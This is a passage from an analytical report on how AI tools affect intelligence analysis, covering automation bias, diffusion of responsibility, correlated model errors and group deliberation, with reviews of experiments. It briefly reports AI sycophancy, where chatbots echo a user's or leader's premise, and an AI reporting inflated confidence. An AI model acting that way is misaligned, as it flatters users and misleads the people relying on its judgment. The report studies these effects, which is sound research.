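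So automation bias is not a general readiness to obey machines. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid, but followed it anyway. The most likely reason for the difference is the effort that checking takes. A radiologist looks at the scan anyway and forms her own opinion, which she then weighs against the AI's. A student tracking a target with a joystick had to look away from it to check the aid. Much intelligence work is more like the student's task, because the software is meant to spare people from reading 9,000 items.

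### A second pair of eyes

Aircraft have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether this works when a machine makes the first mistake. She had 48 students fly the simulator alone and another 96 fly it in pairs. In each pair, the pilot held the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same display and worked through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The instructions made both responsible for monitoring. Over four flights, the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

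*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports that crews and solo pilots, taken together, missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number, and neither did a display prompt to verify each instruction. An explicit warning about automation bias did reduce commission errors.

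Suppose a pilot and co-pilot each missed 1.85 of six events, or 31 per cent, but watched independently and spoke up whenever they noticed something the other had missed. Both would miss the same event less than 10 per cent of the time, so the crews would have missed about 0.6 of the six. By the same reasoning, they would have followed about 1.8 wrong instructions instead of 3.25. Gains that large should have shown up with 48 crews and 48 individuals, though a small benefit could have escaped notice.

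The co-pilots may have missed the same events as the pilots, or noticed them and kept quiet, or spoken up and failed to persuade. The scores record only which buttons the pilot pressed, so they don't show which of these happened. A co-pilot with no arithmetic to do might have caught more, but few offices can afford a second analyst whose only job is to watch the first.

Mosier's group at NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots in a flight simulator, and these crews made the same kinds of error. This suggests that the errors are not limited to inexperienced students. Every pilot flew as part of a pair, so without solo pilots for comparison, the study cannot show whether having a second pilot helps.

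One reason for the crews' disappointing performance is diffusion of responsibility. When two people share a duty, each may feel less need to carry it out. Psychologists call the resulting drop in effort social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in three-person groups as they did alone.

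*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* isolates this effect in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-six participants handled three tasks at once, including monitoring an automated process. Some worked alone. The experimenters told a second group that a crewmate was monitoring the same process. They told a third group the same thing, and added that they would track each person's monitoring and report it back. People who had heard only about the crewmate cross-checked the automation significantly less than either of the other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. They had no discussion with the crewmate and felt no pressure from him, so the belief that he was also monitoring was enough to reduce their checking.

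The benefit of a second monitor disappears if both people check much less than one would alone. Suppose an analyst working alone checks 60 per cent of the system's conclusions, leaving 40 per cent unchecked. If a second analyst independently checks at the same rate, only 16 per cent go unchecked. But if each then relaxes and checks 37 per cent, the unchecked share returns to about 40 per cent, even though the team has twice the staff. This calculation overstates how much the team checks, because it assumes that the two analysts choose what to check independently. If both skip the items that the system ranked low, those items go unchecked however carefully they check the rest.

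The third group in the chemical plant study also believed they had a crewmate, but they expected someone to look at their own record, and they checked more. Having a colleague need not make people careless if each person has to answer for a separate piece of work. When two people sign one joint assessment, they lose that separate responsibility.

### Counting votes without discussion

Baker and colleagues also used the drone data to simulate teams whose members never spoke to one another. They grouped the seventeen people's recorded answers into teams of two, four, six and eight, and calculated each team's decision by giving faster responses more weight.

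When the AI was right, the eight-person teams were right at least 99 per cent of the time. When it misled people, the teams still reached 100 per cent accuracy with the slow AI, but only 74 per cent with the fast one. Baker and colleagues attribute the gap to correlated error. In their account, the fast AI made people comply at once, so they made the same error and the vote could not correct it.

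The explanation is plausible, but the team scores do not establish it. If errors were completely independent, eight people who were each right 50.2 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority only about half the time, and eight who were each right 61.1 per cent of the time would do so about 73 per cent of the time. Both sets of simulated teams beat these figures, presumably because the speed of a response gave some indication of whether it was correct. Finding out how far the errors were shared would require counting how often two people were wrong about the same object and comparing that with chance. The study's 11.7 million simulated decisions do not help with this, since they all come from the same seventeen people.

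A majority vote is more accurate than the individual members when most of them are right most of the time. Bad advice can reduce every member's accuracy to chance, and then voting cannot help, whether or not their errors are correlated. Adding the brain signals raised the eight-person teams' accuracy from 74 to 82 per cent, but few analysts will want to wear an electrode cap at work.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a misleading AI can leave people "confidently incorrect", and give this as one reason to use brain signals instead of people's own reports. Their results cover accuracy and brain activity but not confidence.

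### Groups that talk it over

The crews and the simulated teams had little chance to argue. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave people that chance, and groups did better than individuals. Forty-six Master's students worked through 19 logic puzzles with an assistant that looked like a chatbot but showed prepared answers, 13 of them right and six wrong. The first nine were all correct, so that participants would learn to trust the assistant. Twenty-two students worked alone with it and the others worked in groups of four. Everyone first answered privately. Some groups then saw the assistant's answer before talking for two minutes, while others talked for a minute, settled on an answer, and had another minute to revise it after seeing the assistant's.

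The assistant was right on 68 per cent of the puzzles, and individuals who used it got 69 per cent right in the end. Groups that talked before seeing its advice got 75 per cent right, and groups that saw the advice first got 79 per cent. Group members were also less likely than individuals to replace a correct answer with a wrong one from the machine. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that colleagues can catch a machine's error.

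The result comes from only six groups according to the paper, although the degrees of freedom in its statistical tests imply seven. Neither type of group beat the assistant by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.11 and p = 0.30). Even these p-values are too low, because the tests treat every puzzle as a separate observation when the same few groups solved them all.

Among the groups that talked first in Natali and colleagues' study, the assistant's advice improved accuracy about twice as much as discussion did. Combining the members' private answers, with more weight for the more confident, gave 50 per cent correct. Discussion raised this to 58 per cent, and the advice then raised it to 75. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that talking with peers is the "most powerful booster" of human performance. The groups do seem to have been good at telling good advice from bad,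 since they finished above the assistant's own score and must have overruled it on some of its mistakes.

The puzzles helped them do so, because a logic puzzle has an answer that one person can demonstrate to the others. A group needs only one member who sees the answer and can explain it. An analyst who is right about whether a brigade will attack next week can point to evidence, but she cannot prove her answer before the meeting ends. The experiment also ensured that everyone came to the discussion with their own answer, which is not guaranteed in an office where people open the software before thinking about the question.

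The experiment is less informative about groupthink. Natali and colleagues conjecture that groups which talked first may have become attached to their answer and pushed the machine's advice aside. But those groups also had half as long to consider the advice, which could by itself explain a four-point gap. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2023), which compared groups and individuals using an AI to assess how likely offenders were to commit further crimes. Many of those groups began their discussion with topics related to the AI's recommendation. Natali and colleagues think this could anchor a group on the machine's answer, while differences of opinion among the members could weaken this effect.

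### How discussion could amplify the machine's answer

If the machine's answer opens the discussion, it can gain weight as people repeat the reasons for it. The five analysts in the brigade example have all read the same one-page summary. The chief begins with its conclusion, an 80 per cent chance of an exercise. The first analyst agrees and mentions the parked fuel lorries, and the second agrees and mentions the officers on leave. Both facts come from the summary. By the time the fifth analyst speaks, she has heard four people give reasons for the same view. Their opinions are closer to one than to four because they rest on the same summary, just as the many reports from Curveball rested on one source. It would still be natural for her to count them separately. Chiang's groups did start with the recommendation, but none of the experiments with crews, puzzles or drones measured how often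 members repeated a machine's reasons, or tested whether the repetition changed anyone's mind.

The facts analysts leave out may do more damage than the ones they repeat. Only the fifth analyst opened the message about blood supplies, so the team can use it only if she brings it up. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know in a short meeting, a fact that all five know will come up 83 per cent of the time, because any of them can raise it. The message will come up 30 per cent of the time. This can happen even if nobody hides anything or feels pressured. Groups without any software have the same problem, but a system that shows everyone the same forty items greatly increases the number of facts they all know. The team then spends most of the meeting on the summary, which leaves less time for anything one person found outside it. The 30 per cent rate is invented,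 and experiments with AI advice have not yet tested this effect. They mostly gave all members the same puzzle or image, so nobody had private information to leave out.

Confidence can also pass from a machine to a person. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues report preliminary results from the University of Essex, again with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In the first of two experiments, twenty people each played a game with an AI partner in which they divided scarce resources among cities hit by a pandemic. The person and the AI each chose an amount and stated their confidence, and the team adopted the more confident choice. Two versions of the AI made identical choices, but one always reported confidence ten percentage points higher.

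People who played with the overconfident version of the AI gradually became more confident, but their choices did not improve, and their confidence was unrelated to how good their choices were. Teams of a person and the AI still chose optimally roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for people working alone and about 65 per cent for the AI alone. In both versions, the AI's confidence tracked the quality of its choices, which made the rule of following the more confident partner useful.

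The second experiment, with twenty other people, introduced an AI that imitated the average human player from the first. People trusted it more than the original AI, with median ratings of 75 and 65 per cent respectively, but their teams performed worse with it. Players who worked with the original AI gradually moved towards its better strategy, while those who worked with the human-like one kept their initial strategy, which it shared. An adviser that shares its users' approach is easy to trust but corrects few of their mistakes, because it adds so little variety.

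Each team in these two experiments had only one human member, so Nijjar and colleagues could not observe whether people pass on to one another the confidence they get from an AI's recommendation. If they do, a chief who judges an assessment by how sure his analysts sound could be misled, because four analysts who all relied on the same recommendation will sound as if each had looked into the matter independently.

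The analyst with the message about blood supplies then has to disagree with all of them. Asch's subjects gave way even when they could see that the majority was wrong. She has only one intercept, which might have an innocent explanation, and the agency's approved software agrees with her colleagues. She must explain why four competent people and a system with a good record have all misread the evidence. If she is right, her colleagues' judgments were never independent of the system's and all five share one error, but to her they look like five separate reasons to think she is mistaken.

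The participants in the Carnegie workshop expected this kind of reluctance, but their expectation remains untested. Natali and colleagues recorded only one joint answer from each group, so their data cannot show how often a member who was right gave way. A simple experiment could test this directly by giving every group the same lone dissenter and the same majority, with a machine's recommendation supporting the majority in half of the groups. Researchers would then count how often the dissenter changed her answer or never gave it.

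## Do different AI systems make different mistakes, and do people absorb them?

The analyst who found the message about blood supplies could give the same evidence to two more AI systems, each from a different company. If all three systems conclude that the brigade is on exercise, she will probably drop her objection. Their agreement is strong evidence if they tend to make mistakes on different questions, but it is worth little more than a single answer if they tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

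### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, is the standard treatment. It models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have good reason to adopt the same algorithm, but the firms can make worse choices overall when they all do, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgment any of them would otherwise use. Spiro compares this to banks that used the same risk models, whose holdings looked diversified until they all failed together.

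Buying AI products from different suppliers may not give a team much protection against shared mistakes. Many products are adaptations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build on, so two suppliers may be selling the same model under different names.

Separately built models can share mistakes. Their developers train them on much of the same public internet, so a false claim repeated on thousands of websites will reach all of them. Developers then tune the models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters at different companies may reward similar habits. Some developers also train models on text written by other models, which can pass on those models' errors along with their skills. Spiro suggests shared data, similar tuning and similar internal design as explanations, but did not test how much each contributes.

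Systems with nothing in common can also fail together. If an enemy stages a convincing exercise, the evidence itself will mislead competent software of any design. A second system helps only if it uses different evidence or would interpret the same evidence differently.

### How alike are their mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. A ministry that buys the best model from each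 supplier may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Models also respond similarly to requests that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Because a metaphor can't be wrong, this result shows similarity, not shared error. But analysts make open-ended requests too, and one who asks three models what else might explain a brigade's movements may get the same short list from each.

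Spiro's study is closer to intelligence work because it covers forecasts of real events. It used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with outcomes known between 2019 and 2025. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received each question with some background and gave a single probability. The error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs.

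The average correlation was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges (Spiro puts it at 1.3). All three also overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

A correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors is less serious than it sounds. Two forecasters who know nothing could toss separate coins, each answering 40 per cent for heads and 60 per cent for tails. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, although their forecasts are unrelated. This is because both errors include the same outcome, which varies far more than the forecasts do. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with much lower correlations among human forecasters, but those come from a 2014 paper, published before Metaculus existed. Spiro did not compare individual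 people with models on the same questions, which would be the fair comparison.

Another reason for caution is that some models may have learned the outcomes in training, although the correlation barely changed when Spiro excluded 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The prompt also told the models not to explain their reasoning, but analysts would not normally use them that way. Their makers have since replaced all three models. Newer models may be more accurate, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect their remaining errors to be more independent.

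Kohli's panel of nine models also made correlated judgments on a different task, so it was equivalent to about two independent judges. The size of the correlation depends on the questions and the method, but none of these studies supports treating models from different companies as independent.

### What agreement among AI advisers is worth

An office that already consults several AI systems can learn from how often they disagree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent advisers should split. If twenty advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right in more than 99.999 per cent of cases, but at least two of them dissent from the rest in about 61 per cent. Frequent disagreement is therefore normal even in a very accurate panel.

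A panel can therefore agree too often. Sasahara and colleagues call this lack of disagreement a "dissent deficit", and treat it as a sign of shared error once they have allowed for easy questions and differences in accuracy. Without those allowances, the rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. They cite a measurement in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice questions. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models would disagree 18 per cent of the time if each were 90 per cent accurate, and 32 per cent if each were 80 per cent accurate. An 18 per cent rate would therefore be consistent with independence in the more accurate pair but would suggest heavy overlap in the less accurate one.

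Shared error can make a unanimous vote less reliable than a divided one. Suppose five programs judge whether photographs show missile launchers. In one case out of twenty, the enemy uses a type of cover that makes all five wrong. In the other nineteen, each program is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A chief who follows a four-to-one majority will be wrong about once in 65 times, but one who follows a unanimous verdict will be wrong about once in seven, because most unanimous errors come from the cover. Sasahara and colleagues refer to earlier work on this "paradox of unanimity".

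People don't seem to make this adjustment naturally. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups struggled with potentially misleading evidence, often treating correlated signals as independent. The analyst with the blood-supply message would make the same mistake if she counted three chatbots as three independent sources.

How software presents the votes also matters. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right in 93.8 per cent of cases overall, but in only 84.5 per cent of those where the vote is eight to six. A screen that shows only the winning answer hides that difference. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority answer visible when it identifies a potentially serious risk. A warning of an attack would meet that condition. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, though,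 and don't show how real users respond to a visible split.

Consulting the systems separately also matters. Sasahara and colleagues mention experiments in which language models answered questions correctly alone but incorrectly after seeing an apparent consensus of other models. If the agency's software passes the first system's conclusion to the second, it recreates the cascade that can happen when analysts sign one after another.

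### One rule, several readings

Models differ in some kinds of work. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) compared how commercial chatbots read policy documents. They gave the chatbots identical instructions to score each document on five themes: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. They used 91 model policies, then tested the results on another 883 documents about AI governance.

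One document was a Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. When the researchers asked what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all treated it as a national security document. When they added a detailed checklist of the kind a trained policy analyst might use, ChatGPT and Claude identified cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still described the rule mainly as an export control. Across the documents, Grok put more than 70 per cent of its weight on a single theme per bill. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy.

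This is good evidence that models are not all interchangeable. An agency that changes supplier may change what its analysts notice. But the scores measure how much the models emphasised each theme, and two models that emphasise different themes can still miss the same clause. The five systems also fell roughly into two camps, because the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved much like Grok.

The differences appeared only under the more demanding instructions. A hurried official who asks each chatbot for the gist might get the same answer from all of them and never learn that they differ on the details. Carvão and colleagues add that results can change with the wording of the prompt or with a software update. They cannot tell whether the differences come from training, tuning or product design, but they argue that the pattern is too consistent to be explained by random variation.

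A government could benefit from this variety if it compared the readings side by side. If each agency buys one chatbot and reads only its summaries, no single reader sees how the summaries differ across agencies.

### Have the models' errors reached human forecasts?

Correlated models do not necessarily make people's judgments more alike, because people might ignore the models, correct for their mistakes, or take useful facts from them without adopting their conclusions. Spiro looked for an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023.

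The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. However, people and models can both move towards the truth as evidence builds up, without influencing each other. When Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, little of this relationship remained. If a model's forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, the estimate implies that the crowd moved about half a point towards it. The margin of error runs from half a point away from the model to a point and a half towards it.

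That is a weak test. By Spiro's own calculation, it had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people are likely to have been using it routinely, and the comparison used answers from later models. The crowd was also much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so these forecasters had little reason to defer to them.

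Metaculus also reports the crowd's forecast as a weighted median. A median can stay the same while individual forecasts move closer together, so the study could not detect that kind of homogenisation.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, people and models tended to overestimate and underestimate on the same subjects. Across five subject areas, their patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of events by 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing, so a person who consults one may have her own mistake confirmed by a source that seems independent.

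The inference is plausible, but it rests on only five subject areas, and that match comes from only sixteen technology questions. The calculation also subtracts the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts, so a run of late products would make people and models look equally overoptimistic, whatever the models had learned. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of −0.28, but that too may be chance.

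Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence about influence because it assigned participants their assistants. Even the deliberately overconfident assistant helped its users about as much as the careful one. People apparently took something useful from the conversations without simply copying a flawed answer, though six questions are too few to show how often that happens. Neither study covers analysts who must use an approved system all day.

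### Letting people choose their aids

If a single aid makes people's judgments converge, offering several might preserve some variety. In *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, Atwell and Twyman (2023) tested whether people choose well from a set of decision aids, which they define as information, ways of framing a problem, or rules of thumb. They compared crowds whose members chose their own aids with crowds given the same aids at random, which separates the effect of choosing from the effect of the aids themselves.

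In the first experiment, 947 people predicted the previous month's American inflation rate before the government published it. In the second, 1,198 people estimated the number of sweets in a bowl. In both, the crowds whose members chose their aids were more accurate, although the members had not mostly chosen the aids that gave the best individual estimates. They used different aids and so made different errors, which offset one another.

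Suppose a brigade has 100 tanks. One decision aid uses satellite images and estimates 90, while a less accurate aid uses fuel deliveries and estimates 115. If everyone follows the satellite estimate, the team's average is ten tanks too low. If half the team follows each aid, the average is 102.5, which is closer to the true number even though half the members are using the less accurate aid.

Choice helps here because one estimate is too high and the other too low. If both were 10 or 15 tanks too low, splitting the team between them would not help. For the same reason, three chatbots from three companies may offer less real choice than one chatbot, a fuel record and a table of how similar deployments ended. Atwell and Twyman did not test that comparison. Their definition also compares free choice with random assignment, so a positive result does not show that free choice is better than giving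 everyone the most accurate aid.

An agency could unintentionally undo the benefit if its software opens on a recommended summary and puts the other aids behind a menu, because most people will probably start with the summary.

### When the model agrees with its user

Unlike a shared error, sycophancy tends to preserve the differences between people's estimates. Suppose three analysts put the chance of an attack at 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and each discusses it with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user. They may all keep their original estimates but become surer of them, like the chatbot users in the Princeton experiment. Their next meeting would then be harder, because each would believe that an outside adviser had endorsed her view.

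That protection disappears when everyone starts from the same view. Suppose a commander wrongly writes that the brigade is on exercise and asks five staff officers to assess its readiness. Each officer pastes the commander's wording into a chatbot. If the chatbot's answers follow the premise, all five reports will repeat the commander's error, even though the chatbot has no consistent bias about brigades.

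In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, an essay for TIME, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns of this danger at the top of government, where AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A president usually knows that human advisers may flatter to protect their careers, but may not suspect software of flattery.

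Sycophancy and shared error need different checks. To check for sycophancy, an analyst can ask the model the same question twice, saying once that she believes a brigade is about to attack and once that she believes it is not. If the answer follows her stated belief, it adds nothing to her evidence. But this check won't detect an error that the model makes both times, so she also needs evidence from outside the model.

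### When every report sounds the same

Language models can also make people's writing more alike while leaving their underlying judgments different. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), University of Southern California researchers led by Zhivar Sourati and Morteza Dehghani found that when models polished or rewrote people's texts, the main content survived but the styles became more alike. The rewritten texts also carried weaker signs of the writers' personal characteristics.

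An experienced reader of intelligence reports uses such traces. She may know that one office hedges everything and that another writes "probably" only when it means it. She may infer from an awkward paragraph that two authors disagreed and compromised. If a model has rewritten all the reports in the same confident prose, she can no longer tell which sentences an analyst argued over and which the model supplied. The Southern California research did not involve intelligence reports, so we can only guess how much readers would lose in practice.

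Writing style is a poor guide to whether reports are independent. Three offices may reach their conclusions separately and then use the same model to tidy the text, which makes independent work look copied. Or one model may draft all three reports, and each office may change enough words to make them look separate. The reader needs to know who judged what, and from which evidence. Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and whether anyone validated the result. For an intelligence report, the record would also have to list the original items a person had read.

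### Agencies that share a model

The same difficulty arises between whole agencies. *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a HeadTopics news summary that appears to cover Yarhi-Milo's essay, sets out the argument that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will probably rely on the same foundation models, built from overlapping data. Many of their assessments could then agree because they have a common origin, and a president might take that agreement as confirmation.

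According to the essay, a president also loses information when a model combines several opinions into one. On 1 May 2011, President Obama's advisers had largely the same intelligence but gave different assessments of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In the essay's hypothetical, an AI system merges their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. The figure looks precise, but it hides which evidence each adviser believed and how they weighed the risks of acting or waiting. Obama could question advisers who disagreed, but with only the number he would not have known what to ask.

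This forecast about how governments will use AI rests on an assumption about which models they will buy. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions the State Department's StateChat and the Defense Department's NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, but we can't tell from the names whether these tools use different models or the same one.

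Agencies that share a model could still reach different conclusions, because they hold different secret evidence, ask different questions, and can get different answers from the same model when the prompt changes. The risk of a shared mistake is greatest when the agencies also share evidence or all adopt the White House's phrasing of the question. In those cases, four agreeing reports may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

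## What do experiments with soldiers, officials and intelligence analysts show?

A shared model spreads its mistakes through an agency only if the staff accept them. Most of the evidence on whether people do so comes from students, amateur forecasters and other volunteers, who may behave differently from professionals. Fewer studies involved soldiers, intelligence analysts and senior officials. These suggest that an AI tool can improve a soldier's analysis, and that senior officials question a machine's warning closely, at least in an exercise. They reveal much less about groupthink, because the researchers mostly scored each person against a right answer or recorded a single joint decision, and did not check whether people who had seen the same output made the same mistakes.

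### Soldiers with an AI search tool

A trial at the Bundeswehr University in Munich closely resembled ordinary intelligence work. For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 active-duty soldiers, aged 20 to 33, who were studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security. The researchers excluded one for technical reasons, which left 14 who worked with an AI tool and 15 without it.

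Each soldier had 30 minutes to prepare answers for a commander about the sarin attack of April 2017 on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said that Syrian bombs had hit an insurgent store of it. The soldiers could use 50 news articles, all of which contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". Only about a third were directly useful, while another third mentioned the attack in passing and the rest were unrelated.

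The deepCOM tool answered questions in plain German and cited the articles it had used. It also shortened the articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The control group used the same screen, but with an ordinary keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Everyone spent 25 minutes answering 21 questions and five minutes rating how likely various statements were, on NATO's five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely".

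Seven military intelligence experts provided the reference answers by doing the same tasks without the AI functions or a time limit, which took them almost four hours on average. Scored against these answers, the soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points and those without it 11.5 (p = 0.007). The gain came mainly from questions that could be answered with a few words or a number. On questions that called for an argument, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI users' likelihood ratings were also closer to the experts', but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

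The AI users were no more confident in their ratings than the control group, and both groups were less confident than the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that the soldiers knew they had not had time to read everything. The soldiers in Munich did better work without becoming more confident in it, the opposite of what happened to the people who played with Nijjar's overconfident AI.

Two of the questions were traps whose correct answer was "none". One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that looked like a reply. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied these answers. The AI group outscored the control group on every question but one, so at least one soldier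 with the tool must have answered at least one of the traps correctly. Most of the others could still have copied the mistake.

The tool's design makes such copying more worrying for a team than for one analyst. Nitzl and colleagues consider it an advantage that the AI search gives the same answer however the user words the question. With a keyword search, an analyst who types "airfield missiles" and a colleague who types "Shayrat strike" get different lists and read different articles. This wastes time, but one may find something the other missed. An AI search that takes both to the same passage removes this variety, and if the passage is misleading, both start from the same error.

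The experiment could have tested this, since 14 people used the same tool on the same articles, but Nitzl and colleagues compared each soldier with the experts, not with the other soldiers. The published spread of scores is only weak evidence. On the two blocks of questions where the tool helped most, the standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the group's average) was 0.6 points with AI, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 without it. Over the whole test, it was 7.6 points with AI and 4.7 without. The AI users probably scored similarly on the easy facts because most of them had found the right answer, and differed more in how far they got with the rest. The scores can't show whether the soldiers made the same errors, because two soldiers who each lost three points may have lost them on different questions.

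Nitzl and colleagues do not name the language model behind deepCOM. They submitted the paper in December 2024, so the model is at least two generations old, and the highlighting function used a design Google published in 2018. A current model would probably be better at recognising that the articles contain no answer. But analysts would use it on thousands of documents instead of 50, which would make it harder to find the passages it overlooked.

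### When disagreement between analysts is the problem

Some researchers want analysts to agree more. *A Sea Change for Intelligence Analysis?*, from Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), describes how professionals such as intelligence analysts often make decisions that differ significantly from those of their peers, and even from their own earlier ones. Whether an intercept is passed on can therefore depend on which analyst is on shift.

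Labib, Chakhar and colleagues (2022) built a tool to reduce such errors in British military signals intelligence. The Team Information Decision Engine (TIDE) learns analysts' preferences and combines their individual scores into a joint one. In a series of trials, it made both individual and team work more effective and efficient, according to the abstract reproduced by CREST.

The value of variety among analysts depends on how an office divides its work. If each intercept goes to a single analyst, the analysts' errors cannot offset one another, so the office should aim for individual accuracy and can ignore the loss of variety. If five analysts score the same intercept and their chief averages the scores, variety can be worth keeping, as in the tank example. TIDE at least combines the analysts' own scores, whereas deepCOM gives everyone the same answer. But gains in effectiveness and efficiency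 do not show whether the analysts' remaining mistakes became more alike.

### British officials and an imaginary classifier

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has published two studies on how the country's intelligence community might use machine learning. The first, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta, appeared in December 2022. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study drew on consultations with stakeholders, who thought machine learning was most promising for sifting and prioritising large amounts of data. The study stressed that much depends on analysts' expertise and on a good understanding of the conditions in which they work.

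Consultations of this kind collect opinions and do not measure how often people accept a wrong recommendation, or whether two analysts accept the same one. The report also came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the people consulted were probably not thinking of chatbots. Their preference for using AI to sift material still matters, because colleagues can converge at that stage, before any of them has formed a view.

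The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the second study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In January 2024, they then ran a tabletop exercise about the security of an election with 16 senior officials from several departments. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier, but the researchers had invented both the classifier and its output.

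The officials examined this material much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. A minority asked how the system had performed in the past, how its makers had tested it and what data they had trained it on. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources they understood. They trusted the AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have started an investigation based on its output, but not made a high-stakes decision on that output alone.

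This scepticism is very different from the blind deference that some participants in the Carnegie workshop feared, and closer to how those participants themselves treated an imaginary assistant. But the officials knew that researchers were studying how far they would trust an AI, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour. The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same warning from a human source. The claim that officials were unusually sceptical relies on a comparison with ordinary practice, which nobody measured.

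The exercise is relevant to groupthink because, unlike in the Munich experiment, several decision-makers received the same machine output and discussed it together. Hughes and colleagues describe the reaction of the group as a whole, reporting that everyone was uncomfortable. The 16 people may have reached that view separately, or two or three respected officials may have voiced it early and the rest followed. Private ratings from each official before and after the discussion would distinguish between these explanations.

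The officials' demand for corroboration is sensible if the second source is independent of the AI, but the reporting process that Hughes and colleagues recommend could make it hard for a minister to judge whether it is. The analyst would start with detailed technical information, including the model's error rates and the origin of its training data. She would reduce this to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence, which would help her choose the standard words for probability and confidence in the final report. Interviewees generally thought that the report itself would usually need only to mention that AI had been used.

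These reductions all help a busy reader, who should not have to interpret error rates, but they can also leave out which model was used. A minister reading two reports may learn that AI contributed to both but not that it was the same classifier. Hughes and colleagues also suggest checking outputs across multiple models, which helps less if the models share their errors.

Hughes and colleagues recognise a related risk that an AI triaging intelligence may keep searching the same material while analysts neglect the rest. They present this as a limit on how comprehensive an assessment can be. It also limits how independent several assessments can be if one system selected the material for all of them.

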